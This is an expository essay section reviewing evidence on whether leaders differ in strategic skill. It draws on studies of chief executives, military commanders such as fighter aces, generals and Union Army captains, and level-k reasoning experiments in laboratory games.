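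Bertrand and Schoar's results also suggest that chief executives affect operations more than strategy. Adding chief executives to their model greatly improved its fit for overhead spending, but only slightly improved its fit for acquisitions, which are closer to what people usually mean by strategy. Division heads and chief operating officers contributed more to the fit for acquisitions than chief executives did. Managers who made more acquisitions also tended to have lower returns, so a bold strategic style was not a sign of skill. The doubts about Bertrand and Schoar's method apply to these comparisons too.

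Some of a chief executive's influence comes through hiring. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle (2019), in *The relative importance of CEOS and non-CEOS over firm performance*, estimated how much of the variation in US companies' returns was attributable to 2,687 chief executives and how much to 11,501 other top managers. On average across industries, chief executives accounted for 9.8 percent and the other managers for 7.4 percent. Managers appointed by the current chief executive had a larger effect than those already there, and the gap was wider under longer-serving chief executives. Choosing good colleagues is part of strategic skill as defined here, because it means judging people and persuading them to join. But an analysis that credits the chief executive with the whole team's results will overstate what one person contributes.

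Hospital stays and family deaths mainly reduce an executive's time and attention, so their effects reflect the value of effort more than ability. Quigley and Hambrick argue that modern pay packages encourage large and risky moves, and that this is one reason the measured effect of chief executives has grown. When executives take more risks, their records will differ more even if they are all equally able. Differences in the cost of pay itself explain little of the measured effect, at least in Jenter and colleagues' data. In the 48 cases where they could compare the dead executive's pay with the successor's, the average change was only 0.05 percent of the company's market value a year.

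A new strategy often takes years to pay off, so measuring returns after a delay provides a weak test of whether strategy explains chief executives' effect on their firms. When Quigley and Graffin matched chief executives with returns one year later, the measured effect rose slightly, but with a delay of two or three years it fell substantially. One would not expect that fall if long-term strategy produced most of the effect. However, longer delays also match more executives with results from their successors' time in office, so the fall does not rule strategy out.

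Kleindienst, Haj Youssef and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers can also apply variance decomposition to strategic decisions instead of profits, as earlier work has done for competitive initiatives and resource allocation. Such a study can show that chief executives choose different strategies. To show that some choose better ones, it would also have to compare each company's results with what that company would have achieved under a different strategy.

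## Whether military commanders differ in skill

According to a popular story, the physicist Enrico Fermi once asked General Leslie Groves, the head of the American atomic bomb project, how many generals are great. Groves said about three in every hundred, and that a general needed five major victories in a row to qualify. Fermi replied that opposing forces are usually about equal, so a general has an even chance of winning each battle. The chance of winning five in a row is then (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, so luck alone would produce about three great generals in every hundred, as many as Groves had said there were.

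The conversation may never have happened. In *Is the Result Due to Mathematical Probability or Individual Merit?*, Hunter says he found the story in *Out of the Crisis* by the management thinker W. Edwards Deming, who credited it to John Keegan's *The Face of Battle*. A contributor to the forum thread *"Great generals" and mathematics* says it is not in the memoir by Fermi's wife or in a biography of Groves. The astronomer Carl Sagan told a version without Groves, which he said he had heard at the University of Chicago. Fermi taught there, but Sagan never met him.

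### How long a streak beats luck

The arithmetic shows only that luck could explain Groves's figure. Groves was guessing, and a real count of winning streaks would be a better test. If generals differ in skill, more than 1 in 32 (about 3 percent) should win their first five battles. For example, if half of all generals won 70 percent of their battles and the other half won 30 percent, 8.5 percent would win their first five, even though generals would still win half their battles on average.

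The count would have to allow for career length, because a general who fights more battles has more chances of a streak. Someone who tosses a coin 20 times has a 25 percent chance of getting five heads in a row at some point.

It would also have to allow for the number of generals. If N generals each fight k battles at even odds, the chance that at least one of them wins every battle is:

1 − (1 − 1/2ᵏ)ᴺ

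For this chance to fall below 5 percent, the streak must reach 11 wins if there are 100 generals and 15 if there are 1,000. Few generals fight that many major battles.

Even a streak of 15 wins would not prove that a general was skilled, because the odds in real battles are rarely even. An army strong enough to win 80 percent of its battles under any commander has a 3.5 percent chance of winning 15 in a row. Among 100 generals with such armies, three or four would do it.

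### Fighter aces

Fighter pilots have longer records than generals, and their results depend much more on one person. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Theory of aces*, examined the records of 2,894 German fighter pilots of the First World War to see whether luck could explain the 80 victories of Manfred von Richthofen, the "Red Baron". The pilots had 6,759 credited victories and 810 defeats (deaths or captures only). If all of them had been equally good, each would have had a 10.7 percent chance of losing any of these fights. A given pilot's chance of winning 80 in a row would be about 1 in 8,500, and the chance that at least one of the 2,894 pilots did so would be 29 percent.

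But the pilots were not equally likely to lose every fight:

| Fight | Pilots defeated | Pilots victorious | Defeat rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 434 | 1,327 | 25% |
| 2nd | 138 | 858 | 14% |
| 5th | 30 | 392 | 7% |
| 10th | 5 | 178 | 3% |

Simkin and Roychowdhury think that the weaker pilots died early and the survivors learned from experience, but that nobody can tell how much each contributed. For their main estimate, they assumed each pilot had a fixed defeat rate and worked out which spread of rates best fit the records. Richthofen's most likely rate was 2.5 percent per fight, and about 27 percent of the pilots had a rate that low or lower. They conclude that the top aces owed their scores mostly to luck.

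That conclusion understates the role of skill, though it is right about the differences among the best pilots. A pilot who loses 2.5 percent of fights has a 13 percent chance of winning 80 in a row, about 1,100 times the chance of a pilot who loses 10.7 percent. Only good pilots had a realistic chance of reaching 80 wins, and which of them reached it depended on luck.

The records also have flaws. When two pilots claimed the same aircraft, the one with the higher rank or score sometimes got the credit, which would have inflated the best records. More than 800 pilots never scored a victory and were never wounded or shot down, and many of them probably avoided fights. A dogfight also depends heavily on flying and shooting, so an ace's record is poor evidence of strategic skill.

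### Ranking generals by wins

Arsht (2017), in *Napoleon was the Best General Ever, and the Math Proves it*, published by the website Towards Data Science, tried to rank almost every general in history. The ranking borrows "wins above replacement" from baseball, where it means the number of games a team wins with a certain player beyond what it would win with an easily found substitute. Arsht took the size of the forces and the outcome of each battle from Wikipedia, and used a linear model to estimate how an average general would have done with the same numbers. In essence, a general's score is:

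score = battles won − battles an average general would have won with the same numbers

A win at even odds is therefore worth half a win, and a win with a 30 percent chance of winning is worth 0.7 of a win. At Borodino, outside Moscow, in September 1812, the two armies were roughly the same size and the French held the field, so Napoleon gets about half a win. The formula leaves out the Russian army's escape and Napoleon's loss of most of his own army in the retreat from Moscow.

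A general's rank depends largely on how many battles he fought. Napoleon came first by a wide margin, with 38 wins in 43 battles. If all 43 had been at even odds, his score would be 38 − 21.5 = 16.5. Alexander the Great won all nine of his battles, but at even odds he would score only 4.5. Ranking generals by average score per battle would put Alexander ahead, but it would also tie him with any general who won his only battle at even odds. A better method would shrink the averages of generals with few battles towards the overall average, as Easterly and Pennings did for national leaders.

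Napoleon's record of 38 wins in 43 battles is too good to be luck. A general with an even chance in each battle would do at least that well about once in 8 million careers. Alexander won all nine of his battles, which has a 1 in 512 chance at even odds. If several hundred generals each fought nine battles, it would not be surprising for one of them to match his record by luck.

But ruling out luck doesn't show that Napoleon's generalship made the difference. The model adjusts for the number of soldiers but not for their training, equipment or officers, and as ruler of France, Napoleon could get the best of each. He could also sometimes choose whether to fight. His fame may distort the data too, since Wikipedia's volunteers probably cover his minor victories more fully than those of an obscure general.

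The psychologist Dean Simonton published a more conventional analysis in 1980, relating victory and casualties in land battles to both the generals and their circumstances. When a general's earlier victories predict the next one, it is hard to tell from studies of this kind whether that is because the general is skilled or because the same good army won them all.

### Separating the general from the army

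Trevor Dupuy, a US Army officer turned military historian, built models that adjust for much more than troop numbers. His organization compiled a database of 601 battles and engagements for the US Army, which Bader, Brinkerhoff and colleagues (1986) describe. According to the Dupuy Institute, the method calculates each side's combat power by adding up scores for all its weapons and adjusting for the situation. It then compares the ratio of the two sides' combat power with the outcome, judged by casualties, ground gained and how far each side accomplished its mission.

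If one side did better than its combat power predicted, the modellers can multiply its strength by a "combat effectiveness value" to make the model match history. This is close to the earlier remedy for separating skill from resources, but here the gap between actual and predicted results reflects the whole army's training, morale and supply, the work of every officer from captain to general, and any errors in the model.

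Errors in the records also affect the effectiveness value. The Dupuy Institute accepted criticism from the historian Niklas Zetterling that its data on the Italian campaign of the Second World War were wrong, including its assumptions about German artillery. If a database lists guns that an army didn't have, the army will seem to have fought worse than it did.

Sometimes it isn't clear who won a battle. At Edson's Ridge on Guadalcanal in 1942, the Japanese attackers advanced 2 kilometres against US Marines but suffered heavy casualties. The Dupuy Institute calls the battle at best a draw for the attackers, and more probably a win for the defenders. Anyone who ranks commanders only by wins and losses has to count each such battle as one or the other.

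The Dupuy Institute also reports that the ratio of the two sides' numbers predicted victory poorly in two sets of battles. This is a problem for Arsht's ranking because, if numbers explain little, an average general has a nearly even chance in most battles under the model, and nearly everything else that affected the result counts for or against the commander.

Researchers could try to measure leadership directly. *On the Production of Victory* (Rotte and Schmidt, 2002) treated success in battles from 1600 to 1973 as the product of material and non-material factors, and its results went against the recent emphasis on technology. But ratings of leadership usually come from historians who already know who won. The study of European monarchs used inbreeding to get around this problem, and nobody has found an equivalent for generals.

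### Captains in the American Civil War

Junior officers are easier to study because there are so many of them. *Frontline Leadership* (Ferrara, Dippel and Heblich, 2025) uses records of 2.2 million soldiers in the Union (northern) army of the American Civil War of 1861 to 1865. Each captain led a company of up to about 100 soldiers. About 220,000 soldiers deserted, and the army executed only 147 of them for it, so captains had to keep their soldiers mostly by persuasion and example.

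Ferrara and colleagues followed 8,537 companies week by week. They estimated each captain's quality with a model of this form:

desertions = captain + colonel + company's makeup + calendar week + noise

The company's makeup included its size and how many of its soldiers shared a county or nationality with one another and with the captain. The estimate used only weeks in which the company did not fight, so the researchers could test whether captains who kept their soldiers in camp also kept them in battle.

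Soldiers were less likely to desert in battle under better captains. In the 19 largest land battles, desertions rose by 2.5 percent over three days in companies with better-than-median captains, and by 4.3 percent in the others. Having a captain one standard deviation better reduced a soldier's chance of deserting on the main day of a battle by 1.6 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 3.9 percent.

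Two findings count against the possibility that some companies were full of reluctant soldiers, who might desert more both in camp and in battle whoever led them. First, a captain's estimated quality was unrelated to that of the company's previous captain. If the scores mainly reflected the soldiers, the two should have been similar. Second, when a captain's death in one battle brought in a better captain, desertions in the next battle fell by about 7 percent. Deaths in battle aren't perfectly random, because braver captains run more risks, but the army could not plan these changes as it planned promotions.

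Ferrara and colleagues measured distances on 125 battle maps and found that companies with better captains were neither nearer to the enemy nor further away. More of their soldiers died in battle, so good captains didn't hold their companies together by keeping soldiers safe. More of the captains died too, which suggests that they led from the front. The higher death rates also show that the measure is narrow, since a captain who holds a company together during a hopeless attack gets a good score even if retreating would have been wiser.

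The researchers linked 10,742 captains to the 1860 census and found that age, wealth, literacy, occupation and experience as a manager before the war did not meaningfully predict a captain's score. The scores are noisy because the average company had almost six deserters and three and a half captains, so a typical captain's score rests on about two desertions. But with more than 10,000 captains, a correlation of 0.03 would usually be detectable. Even if the scores had a reliability of only 0.1, a true correlation of about 0.1 with an accurately recorded trait would appear as 0.03, so any strong link with these characteristics would have shown up.

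Soldiers could not identify good captains in advance either. Many companies elected their captains, and early elections were often popularity contests that wealthy or well-connected candidates won. In *Frontline leaders are disappearing. The Civil War shows why that's a problem*, a Washington Post column about the study, Van Dam (2026) writes that these companies would have done just as well by drawing straws.

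After the war, better captains had better-paid occupations. Among 6,900 captains found in both the 1860 and 1870 censuses, each standard deviation of quality was associated with an occupational income score about 7 percent higher in 1870. The score is based on occupation, not actual earnings. There was no such relationship in 1860, and ordinary soldiers who had served under better captains did no better than others, so the captains' advantage probably didn't come from their companies or home towns. Better captains were also more likely to have biographies that described them as heroes, leaders or brave. A good reputation could have helped them find work, but the income result hardly changed when Ferrara and colleagues adjusted for promotions and medals.

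Captains also improved with practice, mostly in their first three or four months. The improvement was small compared with the differences between captains.

This is the strongest evidence that some military officers are persistently better than others at one part of their job, holding a unit together. This part overlaps with strategic skill, which includes persuasion, but Ferrara and colleagues say they did not measure other parts of leadership, such as planning. A Union captain also did not decide where the army would march, when it would fight or what it was fighting for.

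The study also can't show that captains matter more than generals. According to Van Dam, captains had more than three times as much influence on desertion as any general, so an army with excellent captains and mediocre generals would be several times more effective than the reverse. This doesn't follow, because captains saw their soldiers every day and were better placed to affect desertion than any other outcome. A general can lose a war by sending soldiers to the wrong place, even if none of them desert.

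### Whether armies promote their best officers

The Union Army seems not to have promoted officers for skill, so high rank there may not be evidence of it. Ferrara and colleagues found no significant relationship between a captain's quality and promotion to a higher rank, which agrees with historians' accounts that the army had no formal system for recognizing good officers.

*Assessing the Role of Military Leaders' Attributes in Military Effectiveness* (Kılıç, 2024) uses data on 900 Ottoman officers who commanded regiments or larger units in the First Balkan War and at Gallipoli. Kılıç concludes that competence was the key factor in success, and that political loyalty helped at Gallipoli mainly in officers who were also competent. But the regressions predict promotion, and academic success is one of the measures of competence. They can show that the army promoted officers who had done well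 at the military academy, but a study would need a separate measure of results to show that those officers also won more battles.

Even an army that promotes its best junior officers may not get the best generals. Edward Stringer, a retired senior Royal Air Force officer, argues in the Engelsberg Ideas essay *The age of the genius general is over* that the British system rewards young officers who quickly produce a plausible plan and present it confidently. These habits suit a platoon under attack, but senior posts involve more complex problems and allow more time to think. Officers who miss the first opportunity for promotion find it almost impossible to catch up, so the early winners fill those posts. Stringer relies on personal experience, not data, but some of his claims can be checked against psychologists' tests of officers.

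Superiors can also misjudge generals already in command. Stringer notes that Winston Churchill wanted to replace Arthur Tedder, who commanded the Allied air forces in the Mediterranean, and William Slim, who commanded the Fourteenth Army in Burma. But Stringer thinks history has no better commanders than these two. Churchill admired Harold Alexander's bearing and continued to favour him regardless of his results.

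Weak selection at least avoids the problem of range restriction. If armies choose generals without much regard to skill, generals should differ in skill about as much as captains do, and the main obstacle to measuring their skill is the shortage of results.

### Winning battles and winning wars

Soldiers distinguish three levels of command. Tactical command means fighting a battle. Operational command means running a campaign, including deciding where and when to fight and how to use each victory. Strategic command means directing the whole war, including its aims, resources and alliances. In *Napoleon as a General*, Riley warns that there are no simple criteria for greatness in generals, and judges Napoleon separately as a strategist, as a campaigner and on the battlefield.

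Cathal Nolan, a military historian at Boston University, accepts in *Do Generals Matter?* (2019) that a superior general can win a battle or a campaign, but argues that attrition and resources decide long wars between major powers. Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Cannae, Napoleon won at Austerlitz, and Hitler's armies won a series of battles between 1939 and 1941, but all three lost their wars. The winners absorbed repeated defeats, mobilized their economies, found allies and wore the enemy down.

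On this view, a ranking by battles won measures the wrong thing. The American Civil War also fits the pattern of Nolan's examples. Stringer notes that many people think the South had the better battlefield commanders, but the North had more money and industry and won the war.

The opposite view has had famous supporters, including Churchill, whom Stringer quotes as writing that "Nothing but genius, the daemon in man, can answer the riddles of war". Churchill stated this as a conviction, and it would be hard to test. But generals can matter a great deal without being geniuses, and Nolan's argument allows for that in several ways.

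A general can lose a war and still have made a large difference to it. Carthage lost to Rome, which had far more soldiers, but Hannibal fought in Italy for about 15 years. The relevant comparison is with what Carthage would have achieved under an ordinary general, who may well have lost sooner.

Nolan's claim also concerns only protracted wars, so it leaves out wars that a brilliant campaign ended quickly, such as Prussia's seven-week defeat of Austria in 1866. This selection makes generalship look less important than it is.

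Nolan's own account gives leaders' judgment a large role. He writes that wiser leaders told their generals to avoid decisive battles and let the aggressor waste its strength, while the losers overestimated their own skill and underestimated the enemy's resolve. Knowing which kind of war one can win is central to strategic skill, so Nolan's argument is stronger against tactical and operational brilliance than against strategic skill. But it doesn't show that leaders differ much in strategic skill, because a country with greater resources can survive a long war even if nobody planned one.

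Command may also require different skills in different periods. *Michael Taylor on John Keegan, Part II* (2023) discusses Keegan's argument that successful command depends on a society's expectations and technology, including how leaders send orders and how dangerous it is for them to be at the front. Alexander's methods worked with Macedonian soldiers in the fourth century BC. In the London Review of Books essay *Death of the Hero*, the historian Michael Howard cites the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's definition of genius as "a very highly developed mental aptitude for a particular occupation". If that is right, even a great general's ability may be specific to war, or to one kind of war.

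### Fewer results at higher ranks

The Union Army shows how quickly the evidence runs out as rank rises:

| Level | Usual commander | Available results |
|---|---|---|
| Company (about 100 soldiers) | Captain | 8,537 companies, week by week |
| Regiment (about 1,000 soldiers) | Colonel | 1,061 regiments, week by week |
| Army | Major general | 19 largest land battles |
| Whole war | President | 1 war |

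Senior commanders also share responsibility for their results with more people. A company has one captain at a time, but several generals, dozens of colonels and the officials who supplied the army contributed to the victory at Gettysburg. Ferrara and colleagues scored colonels by their regiments' desertions, but unlike the captains' scores, these did not predict how biographers later described the officers. This may be because a regiment's desertions reveal less about its colonel than a company's do about its captain.

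Combining many wars would give researchers more generals to compare, but most would still have only a few battles each. If a single battle's result had a reliability of 0.05 as a measure of a general's skill, slightly less than that of one forecasting question as a measure of a forecaster's skill, five battles would give a reliability of 0.21, and 19 would be needed to reach 0.5. The shuffling test that detected differences among coaches requires a long series of comparable results for each team. Armies rarely have such a series because weapons, enemies and objectives change from war to war.

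At the strategic level, most leaders direct only one major war. Abraham Lincoln won the American Civil War, but one result is not enough to determine how much of the victory was due to skill, and no one can repeat the war under another president.

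## Strategic reasoning measured in laboratory games

Experimenters, unlike historians of war, can put hundreds of people into the same contest. Economists have done this for decades with small games in which everyone knows the rules, the possible moves and the payoffs. One person can play several games in an afternoon, so these experiments can test directly whether skill in one game predicts skill in another.

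### Guessing two thirds of the average

In the best-known game, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects the others to pick at random expects an average of 50 and should pick 33. Someone who expects the others to have worked that out should pick 22. The level-k model describes people by how many of these steps they take. Level-0 players don't think about their opponents, and players at each higher level assume that everyone else is exactly one level below them:

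guess at level k = 50 × (2/3)ᵏ

| Level | Average the player expects | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anything (50 on average) |
| 1 | 50 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 14.8 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 |

The game's Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0, since nobody can then do better by changing only their own number. Few people choose 0. In Rosemarie Nagel's classic 1995 experiment, the average guess was 36.73. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (Wang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same average, 36.56, for the first choices of 72 students at the University of Virginia. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) cites an earlier study in which 73 percent of players were at level 1 or 2 and fewer than 5 percent at level 3.

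Players who reason more deeply don't always win. Given the average guess in Nagel's experiment, the winning number is between 24 and 25, so a level-2 player who guesses 22 beats a level-3 player who guesses 15, and both beat someone who has solved the game and guesses 0. Levine, Bernard and Nagel (2017) therefore distinguish "strategic intelligence", the ability to anticipate what competitors will do, from analytic skill. Analytic skill is enough to find the equilibrium, but winning also takes a good estimate of how deeply the other players will reason.

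### How deeply people can reason and how deeply they choose to

A player may guess 33 because they can't reason any further, or because they can but think the others are guessing at random. *On the persistence of strategic sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015) distinguishes a player's capacity, which is the most steps of reasoning they can manage in a game, from their level, which is the number they actually take. The level can't exceed the capacity but can be well below it.

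Some people do have a low capacity. In an experiment described in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), 72 people played a game of this type against computers that they knew picked numbers at random. The players didn't need to guess what their opponents were thinking, yet 13 of them failed to give the best reply.

How deeply people reason also depends on their beliefs about their opponent and on their incentives. Georganas and colleagues told players when their opponent was the person in the room with the highest or lowest score on a set of quizzes, and in one type of game people reasoned more deeply against the high scorer. Cooper, Fatas and colleagues, in *Consistent Depth of Reasoning in Level-k Models*, found that people tended to reason at higher levels when doing so paid more.

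If beliefs about opponents change from game to game, they can hide a lasting difference in capacity. Suppose Ann can take four steps of reasoning and Bob only two. If Ann expects random play in the first game, she will play at level 1. If Bob expects level-1 opponents, he will play at level 2 and look like the better strategist. In the next game, Ann may expect strong opponents and play at level 4, which would rank her above Bob even though neither player's capacity has changed.

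### Do people keep the same level?

Georganas and colleagues had 116 students at Ohio State University play ten games from two families, without telling them any results along the way.

Four were "undercutting" games. In the simplest, two players each pick a number from 1 to 7. If the opponent picks 5 or higher, a player wins $10 from them by picking 4. If the opponent picks 4 or lower, a player wins $10 from them by picking one less. A level-1 player picks 4, a level-2 player picks 3 and a level-3 player picks 2.

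The other six were two-player guessing games in which each player had a range of allowed numbers and a multiplier. For example, one player picks from 100 to 500 and earns more the closer the number is to 0.7 times the opponent's. The opponent picks from 300 to 900 and aims for 1.3 times the first player's number. A level-1 first player expects the opponent to pick at random, which gives an average of 600, and so picks 0.7 × 600 = 420. A level-2 first player expects a level-1 opponent, who would pick 1.3 × 300 = 390, and so picks 0.7 × 390 = 273.

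| Games compared | Players at the same level in both | Expected by chance | Reversed rankings for each ranking that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% | 0.29 |
| Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% | 0.89 |
| One family with the other | 27.3% | 29.4% | 1.10 |

The last column shows how often the player in a pair with the higher level in one game had the lower level in the other. Chance alone would give a ratio of 1.

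People's levels were fairly consistent across the undercutting games, barely consistent across the guessing games, and no more consistent than chance between the two families. The consistency in the undercutting games may overstate how stable people's reasoning is. Each level corresponds to the same number in three of the four games, so someone who repeated an earlier answer would have looked consistent.

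This is evidence against a strong general trait, but the guessing games were too noisy to rule out a modest one. Reliability can be roughly estimated by dividing the amount by which agreement exceeds chance by the maximum possible amount. This gives 0.42 for a single undercutting game and only 0.05 for a single guessing game. Using the Spearman-Brown formula, the reliabilities are about 0.75 for all four undercutting games together and 0.25 for all six guessing games. If people's true levels in the two families correlated at 0.8, the observed correlation would be about 0.34, which a study of 116 people would almost certainly detect. A true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.17, and the study would miss it about half the time.

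The noise may come partly from the instructions. Only 14 percent of the choices in the guessing games exactly matched the choice predicted for some level of reasoning. Costa-Gomes and Crawford found 49 percent in an earlier experiment with the same type of game, but they admitted only people who could work out the best reply in practice questions. Georganas and colleagues suspect that this training led people to reason in levels, and that many people otherwise use different rules of thumb.

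Other researchers have also found little consistency. Cerigioni and colleagues (2019) reported a correlation of only 0.10 between people's levels in the two-thirds game and in "ring" games, which are very different in form. Cooper and colleagues tested for inconsistency without estimating anyone's level. They designed three types of game in which a person who always reasons at level 1 reacts only to changes in their own payoffs, while a person who always reasons at level 2 reacts only to changes in the rival's. Within any one type, only about 20 percent of people clearly fitted either pattern, and almost nobody fitted the same one in all three. A statistical model that allowed for mistakes still classed 89 percent as switching between levels.

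Yet the same model predicted the overall spread of choices well, even in a type of game the researchers had not used to fit it. A company could therefore use level-k to predict how customers as a group will bid in an auction without being able to predict which customers will reason most deeply.

### Playing against rational computers

The best reply to these results comes from an experiment at National Taiwan University in 2020 and 2021, which removed the uncertainty about opponents. The researchers analysed the choices of 293 students who played two types of game against computers. They told the students that:

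1. The computers try to earn as much as possible.
2. The computers believe that every participant tries to do the same.
3. The computers believe that every participant believes the first statement.

The students therefore had good reason to think as deeply as they could. The instructions did not reveal the computers' moves, because that would have given away the answers.

One type was the ring game, in which four players each choose one of three moves. Players 1, 2 and 3 each receive a payoff that depends on their own move and the next player's. Player 4 has one move that is best whatever the others do, so choosing well as player 4 takes one step of reasoning. Player 3 needs two steps, because player 3 must first work out what player 4 will do. Player 2 needs three steps and player 1 needs four. Each student played all four positions.

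The other type was a guessing game for two players, who picked numbers from 1 to 100 and aimed for a fraction of the opponent's number. When the fraction is two thirds, no guess above 67 can be best, because the opponent can't go above 100. A player who expects the opponent to see this should not go above 45, and each further step of reasoning lowers the limit again. The researchers assigned each student a level based on how many of these limits the student respected. Unlike the standard level-k model, this method doesn't require an assumption about how a level-0 player behaves.

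The students also played every game against choices that other students had made earlier in the experiment. The earlier students' earnings were no longer at stake, so generosity or spite could not affect the comparison. About half the students faced the computers first, and the rest faced the human choices first.

Against the computers, 85 percent of the students reasoned at least as deeply as they did against the human choices. Their levels were also more stable. Of the 293 students, 112 (38 percent) reasoned at the same level in the ring games and the guessing games. Simulations in which the two levels were unrelated rarely produced that much agreement. Against the human choices, agreement was no better than chance.

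The students whose level stayed the same across the two types of game were mostly at the two ends of the scale. Most students at level 1 in the ring games were also at level 1 in the guessing games, and most who solved the ring games completely also did well in the guessing games. Of those who chose the equilibrium throughout the ring games, 66 percent also chose it in all the guessing games when facing computers, compared with 38 percent when facing human choices. But most students at level 2 in the ring games fell to level 1 in the guessing games, and nobody was at level 3 in both.

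Sorting people into only three types predicted behaviour in the guessing games better than the ladder of levels did. The types are people who choose at random, people who avoid obviously bad moves, and people who find the equilibrium. The middle levels may therefore not be real stages of ability. The stable difference seems to be mainly between people who can follow a chain of logic to its end and people who can't.

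So beliefs about opponents probably hide a lasting difference between people. But the experiment revealed it by removing the need to judge other people, which is a large part of strategic skill. In the two-thirds game against ordinary people, for example, a student who always played the equilibrium would lose. Without that need, the task was closer to solving a logic puzzle. The students who reasoned most deeply also did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which asks questions with tempting wrong answers, and on a task that required planning two moves ahead. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure how well people judge the mix of opponents they are likely to meet.

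### Reading players' explanations

Wang and colleagues tried to measure depth of reasoning without replacing the human opponents. They put players into teams of two and let each player send their teammate one message arguing for a choice. Research assistants then judged from the messages how many steps of reasoning each player had taken.

One of their games shows that choices alone can be a poor guide to how many steps of reasoning a player has taken. Ten boxes in a row contain the numbers 19, 18, 17 and so on down to 11, with 20 in the last box on the right. Players earn the number in the box they choose, plus a bonus of 20 if that box is immediately to the left of their opponent's. If a level-0 player takes the 20, a level-1 player should take the 11 next to it, a level-2 player the 12, and so on. By this logic, anyone who chooses 19 has taken nine steps. Many people chose 19, but their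 messages suggested a simpler reason. Of the 47 players who chose 19 or 20, 34 mentioned wanting a safe payoff.

Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.02 between people's choices in this game and their choices in the two-thirds game. The correlation between the levels that the assistants inferred from the messages was 0.26 or 0.27, depending on how they treated ambiguous messages. Neither of these two correlations was statistically significant at the usual threshold (P = 0.096 and 0.055), and the sample was small. Still, a choice is a poor record of the reasoning behind it, so correlations between choices probably understate how consistent people are.

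### A "Strategic Quotient"

*Assessing Actual Strategic Behavior to Construct a Measure of Strategic Ability* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and Mattiassi, 2019) aims to build a counterpart to IQ called the Strategic Quotient. The test consists of ten short games, and each answer earns points according to how well it does against the other test-takers' answers. In one game, people set a price for a product after the other participants have said what they would pay. In another, they decide how to split 100 euros with someone who can reject the offer and leave both with nothing.

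They expected strategic ability to have four parts:

- knowing what other people want
- knowing how capable other people are
- finding the best move in a fixed situation
- reasoning about opponents who are also reasoning

When 187 students in Italy took the test, scores on these four parts were almost unrelated. The highest correlation was 0.22, between judging others' abilities and reasoning about opponents' reasoning, and the lowest was −0.10. The internal consistency of the simpler games was 0.36, compared with 0.88 for the forecasting scores in the Good Judgment Project. A value as low as 0.36 implies that the average correlation between the individual scores was less than 0.05, whereas the average in Spearman's study of the senses and intelligence was 0.38.

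Bilancini and colleagues considered the low consistency a success because they had designed the games to measure different things. It is still a problem for anyone treating strategic ability as one general trait. Adding the scores on the parts gives an index, as in the decathlon, but nothing in these results suggests that someone good at one part will be good at the others.

The test also had flaws that would hide any common factor. Two of the three scores for finding the best move averaged 0.94 and 0.96 out of 1, so nearly everyone did well and the scores could hardly correlate with anything. The students were unpaid, and some may not have tried hard.

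The last two games were more complex and tested whether the index was useful. In one, an army's commander decides whether to burn the bridges behind it, which would rule out retreat. The enemy commander sees this decision, and then both decide whether to attack. Several of the simpler scores predicted success in these games, but no correlation was higher than 0.30. That is roughly what one would expect if a complex contest draws on several separate abilities that each help a little.

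### Intelligence and understanding other minds

Intelligence explains some of the differences between players. Gill and Rosokha found that students who did better on a test of reasoning with patterns were more likely to play at level 2 than at level 1. Cooper and colleagues found that people with higher scores on a similar test chose higher levels more often, though they still switched between levels. But of the five quizzes Georganas and colleagues gave, including a ten-question IQ quiz, only the Cognitive Reflection Test predicted how much people earned across the ten games.

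In a study of more than 700 children, Fe, Gill and Prowse (2022) measured general cognitive ability and theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what other people know, want and intend. Each predicted how deeply the children reasoned in games. Older children also adjusted their play when they learned how able their opponent was. This suggests that strategic reasoning takes more than the abilities that intelligence tests measure, at least in children.

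The same researchers used data from a British study that has followed thousands of children since birth. Children with better theory of mind or higher cognitive ability had better social skills and more education as young adults. Both abilities also help in games, but these were different children from the ones who played the games, so the study doesn't show that good players do better in life. Going further in education is also only loosely related to outmanoeuvring an opponent.

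### From one-shot games to years of strategy

A laboratory game gives the player a list of moves. The test-taker who commands the imaginary army can choose to burn the bridges because the question lists that option, while a real commander would have to think of it. Most of these games also forbid communication, so they can't measure the ability to build a coalition or talk an enemy out of fighting. Wang and colleagues' players did write messages to persuade a teammate, but the assistants scored the messages for reasoning, not persuasiveness.

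Players in these games also know what their opponent knows, whereas real rivals hide information and work to uncover it. Spurlino (2026), in *Rationally inattentive and strategically (Un)sophisticated*, argues from an experiment with a simple trading game that people have a limited ability to predict how well informed their opponent will be. Someone could excel at the two-thirds game and still negotiate without considering what the other side has learned.

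Practice is another difference, because a one-shot game measures only a person's first attempt. Gill and Rosokha studied a game closer to a lasting relationship, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can gain in the short term by exploiting the other. Each round had a 75 percent chance of being followed by another, so a match lasted four rounds on average. The 394 students played 25 matches and chose a complete plan for each, such as copying the opponent's last move. In the first and last matches, they also reported which plans they expected others to choose.

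The expectations matter because the same plan can come from different levels. A student who always refuses to cooperate is using level-1 reasoning if they expect the others to choose at random, and level-2 reasoning if they expect the others to refuse too. Between the first match and the last, the share of students who fitted only level 2 rose from 20 to 33 percent, and the share who fitted only level 1 fell from 15 to 8 percent. About a third fitted neither level at either point. If levels can shift this much in one session, a first attempt is weak evidence of how someone will play against a rival they have studied for ten years.

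The low correlations between games are therefore weak evidence against a general strategic skill, since the games leave out most of what such a skill would include. A high correlation would not have established one either, just as skill at chess doesn't necessarily make someone a good negotiator. The results are a reason not to use a short game to identify good strategists, because a person's level in one game barely predicts their level in another, let alone career success.

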